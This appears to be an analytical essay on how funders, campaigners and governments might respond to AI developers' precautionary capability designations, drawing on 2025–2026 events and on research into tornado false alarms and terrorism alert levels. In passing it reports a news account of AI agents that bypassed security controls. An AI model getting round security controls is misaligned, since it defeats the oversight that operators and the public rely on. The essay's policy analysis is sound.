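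Earlier signs produce more false alarms, so it helps to divide the commitment into stages. Suppose a hard-to-reverse shift costs 6, with 2 for a first stage, such as hiring a director and finding a site, and 4 for the rest. The organization pays the 2 now and the 4 only if the evaluator confirms the capability. At an estimate of 56%, the staged approach has an expected gain of about 0.85, while committing everything at once has an expected loss of 0.4. The estimate needed to justify starting falls from 60% to about 41%, so even a precautionary designation could justify the first stage.

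Waiting for the evaluator before spending anything would have a higher calculated gain, 1.75, but only if an organization loses nothing by starting late. An organization that needs a year usually does lose something.

### What moved governments and researchers

The designations of 2025 and 2026 give limited evidence of how outsiders respond. After Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections in May 2025, the visible response came from researchers, through Epoch AI's review of the biology tests and Greenblatt's comparison with rival models. It is unclear whether any government changed a policy because of the designation.

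Governments did more in the month after OpenAI placed Astra in its Critical tier, but too much else happened at the same time to say why. On September 14 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, wrote to countries and AI developers that the world was "on the cusp of irreversible change", according to AFP's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on September 23, where Britain backed global standards and the United States opposed new international structures for governing AI. At the end of the month, American companies signed an agreement with President Trump that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation. These events also followed the break-in at Hugging Face and Amodei's call for a slower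 pace.

The government action with the clearest cause is California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the break-in prompted. A state attorney general can identify a victim, a date and a defendant from an incident, but not from a designation.

On November 23, thirteen days after Anthropic's determination, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework on AI risk within a year. According to 24.kg's *Искусственный интеллект может стать угрозой человечеству*, he cited technical failures, cyberattacks and developers' own warnings of existential risk, and argued that the world must take such warnings seriously when they come from the people building the technology. Developers' statements therefore seem to influence him, but general warnings may have influenced him more than any announcement about a threshold. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn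 of risks, UN seeks rules*, published three days later, attributes the growing concern to AI agents that bypassed security controls and to company researchers who doubt that some unreleased models are safe to release. It doesn't mention Anthropic's determination.

Forecasters also changed their forecasts in November, but most did so before the determination, in response to METR. It isn't publicly known whether any funders changed their grants because of these three announcements. Foundations often announce grants long after deciding on them and seldom explain the timing, so the lack of a known example is weak evidence that no funder responded.

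If this pattern holds, a campaign group that wants a vote in a legislature should probably prepare its bill and its volunteers for the next incident, and use designations before then to get its experts' analysis to officials. Three announcements in eighteen months are not many to generalize from, and a designation might have a very different effect if the developer demonstrated it in public with a named, widely used product.

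### Tornado warnings and color codes

Outsiders who respond to every precautionary designation will respond to some false alarms. Weather forecasters have long worried that false alarms wear people out, and researchers have tested this idea on tornado warnings, about 75% of which are false alarms in the United States.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. The harm from extra false alarms was about as large as the benefit of longer warning times, which suggested that forecasters couldn't save lives by changing how readily they issued warnings.

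Surveys disagree about the mechanism. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done within a month of a tornado event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, yet they hadn't noticed the false alarms. Almost 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, though more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about their result.

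Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found that a county's actual false alarm rate for tornado warnings did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. About 30% of respondents with usable data lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false.

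The deaths are the more serious evidence, but Simmons and Sutter couldn't observe whether people had ignored the warnings. Fatigue is probably real but smaller than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. Many people still shelter even though three in four warnings are false, and they are right to. A 25% chance of danger justifies a precaution whose benefit would be five times its burden, and going down to the basement has a better ratio than that. The research provides little evidence about expensive responses, where an organization could lose its budget or its credibility with its board over one false alarm.

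People find out within an hour or so whether a tornado came, but nobody has found out whether Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold, so outsiders can't calculate a false-alarm ratio for AI designations. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing from University College London's Warning Research Centre, advises that openness by the warning agency can limit the skepticism false alarms cause. That is another reason for AI developers to publish what became of their precautionary designations.

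The American government's color-coded terrorism alerts suggest that a warning becomes less useful when its level stops changing. The system started in March 2002 with five levels and, according to the television station KION, never went below yellow, the middle one. The Heritage Foundation's *National Terrorism Threat Level*, from a conservative think tank, counts 17 changes in eight years and argues that constant yellow and orange desensitized the public, but does not measure this effect. By April 2011, the level had been orange for aviation and yellow for everyone else for nearly five years. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the Homeland Security secretary, Janet Napolitano, told reporters the system had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics".

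The system also failed the officials who were supposed to act on it. Each federal department had to prepare measures for every level, much as an outside organization might for every tier. But when Congress's auditors surveyed 24 agencies in 2004, 16 had heard of a raised level from the media before homeland security officials told them, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Agencies also reported that a move from yellow to orange barely changed what they did, because their security was already high. An outside organization should check who would tell it that one of its triggers had been met, and what it would then do that it isn't doing already. In November, an organization watching only Anthropic's policy page would not have learned that its trigger had been met.

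When the replacement system started on April 26, 2011, the Department of Homeland Security promised to issue alerts only for specific or credible threats, and to include a summary of the threat, the steps people could take, and an end date (*The New National Terrorism Advisory System*, 2011). Outside organizations can set end dates for their own responses even if developers don't set them for their announcements. A foundation that brings grants forward because of a precautionary designation could decide on the same day that the new schedule will lapse after twelve months unless the developer has published a finding or an evaluator has confirmed the capability by then.
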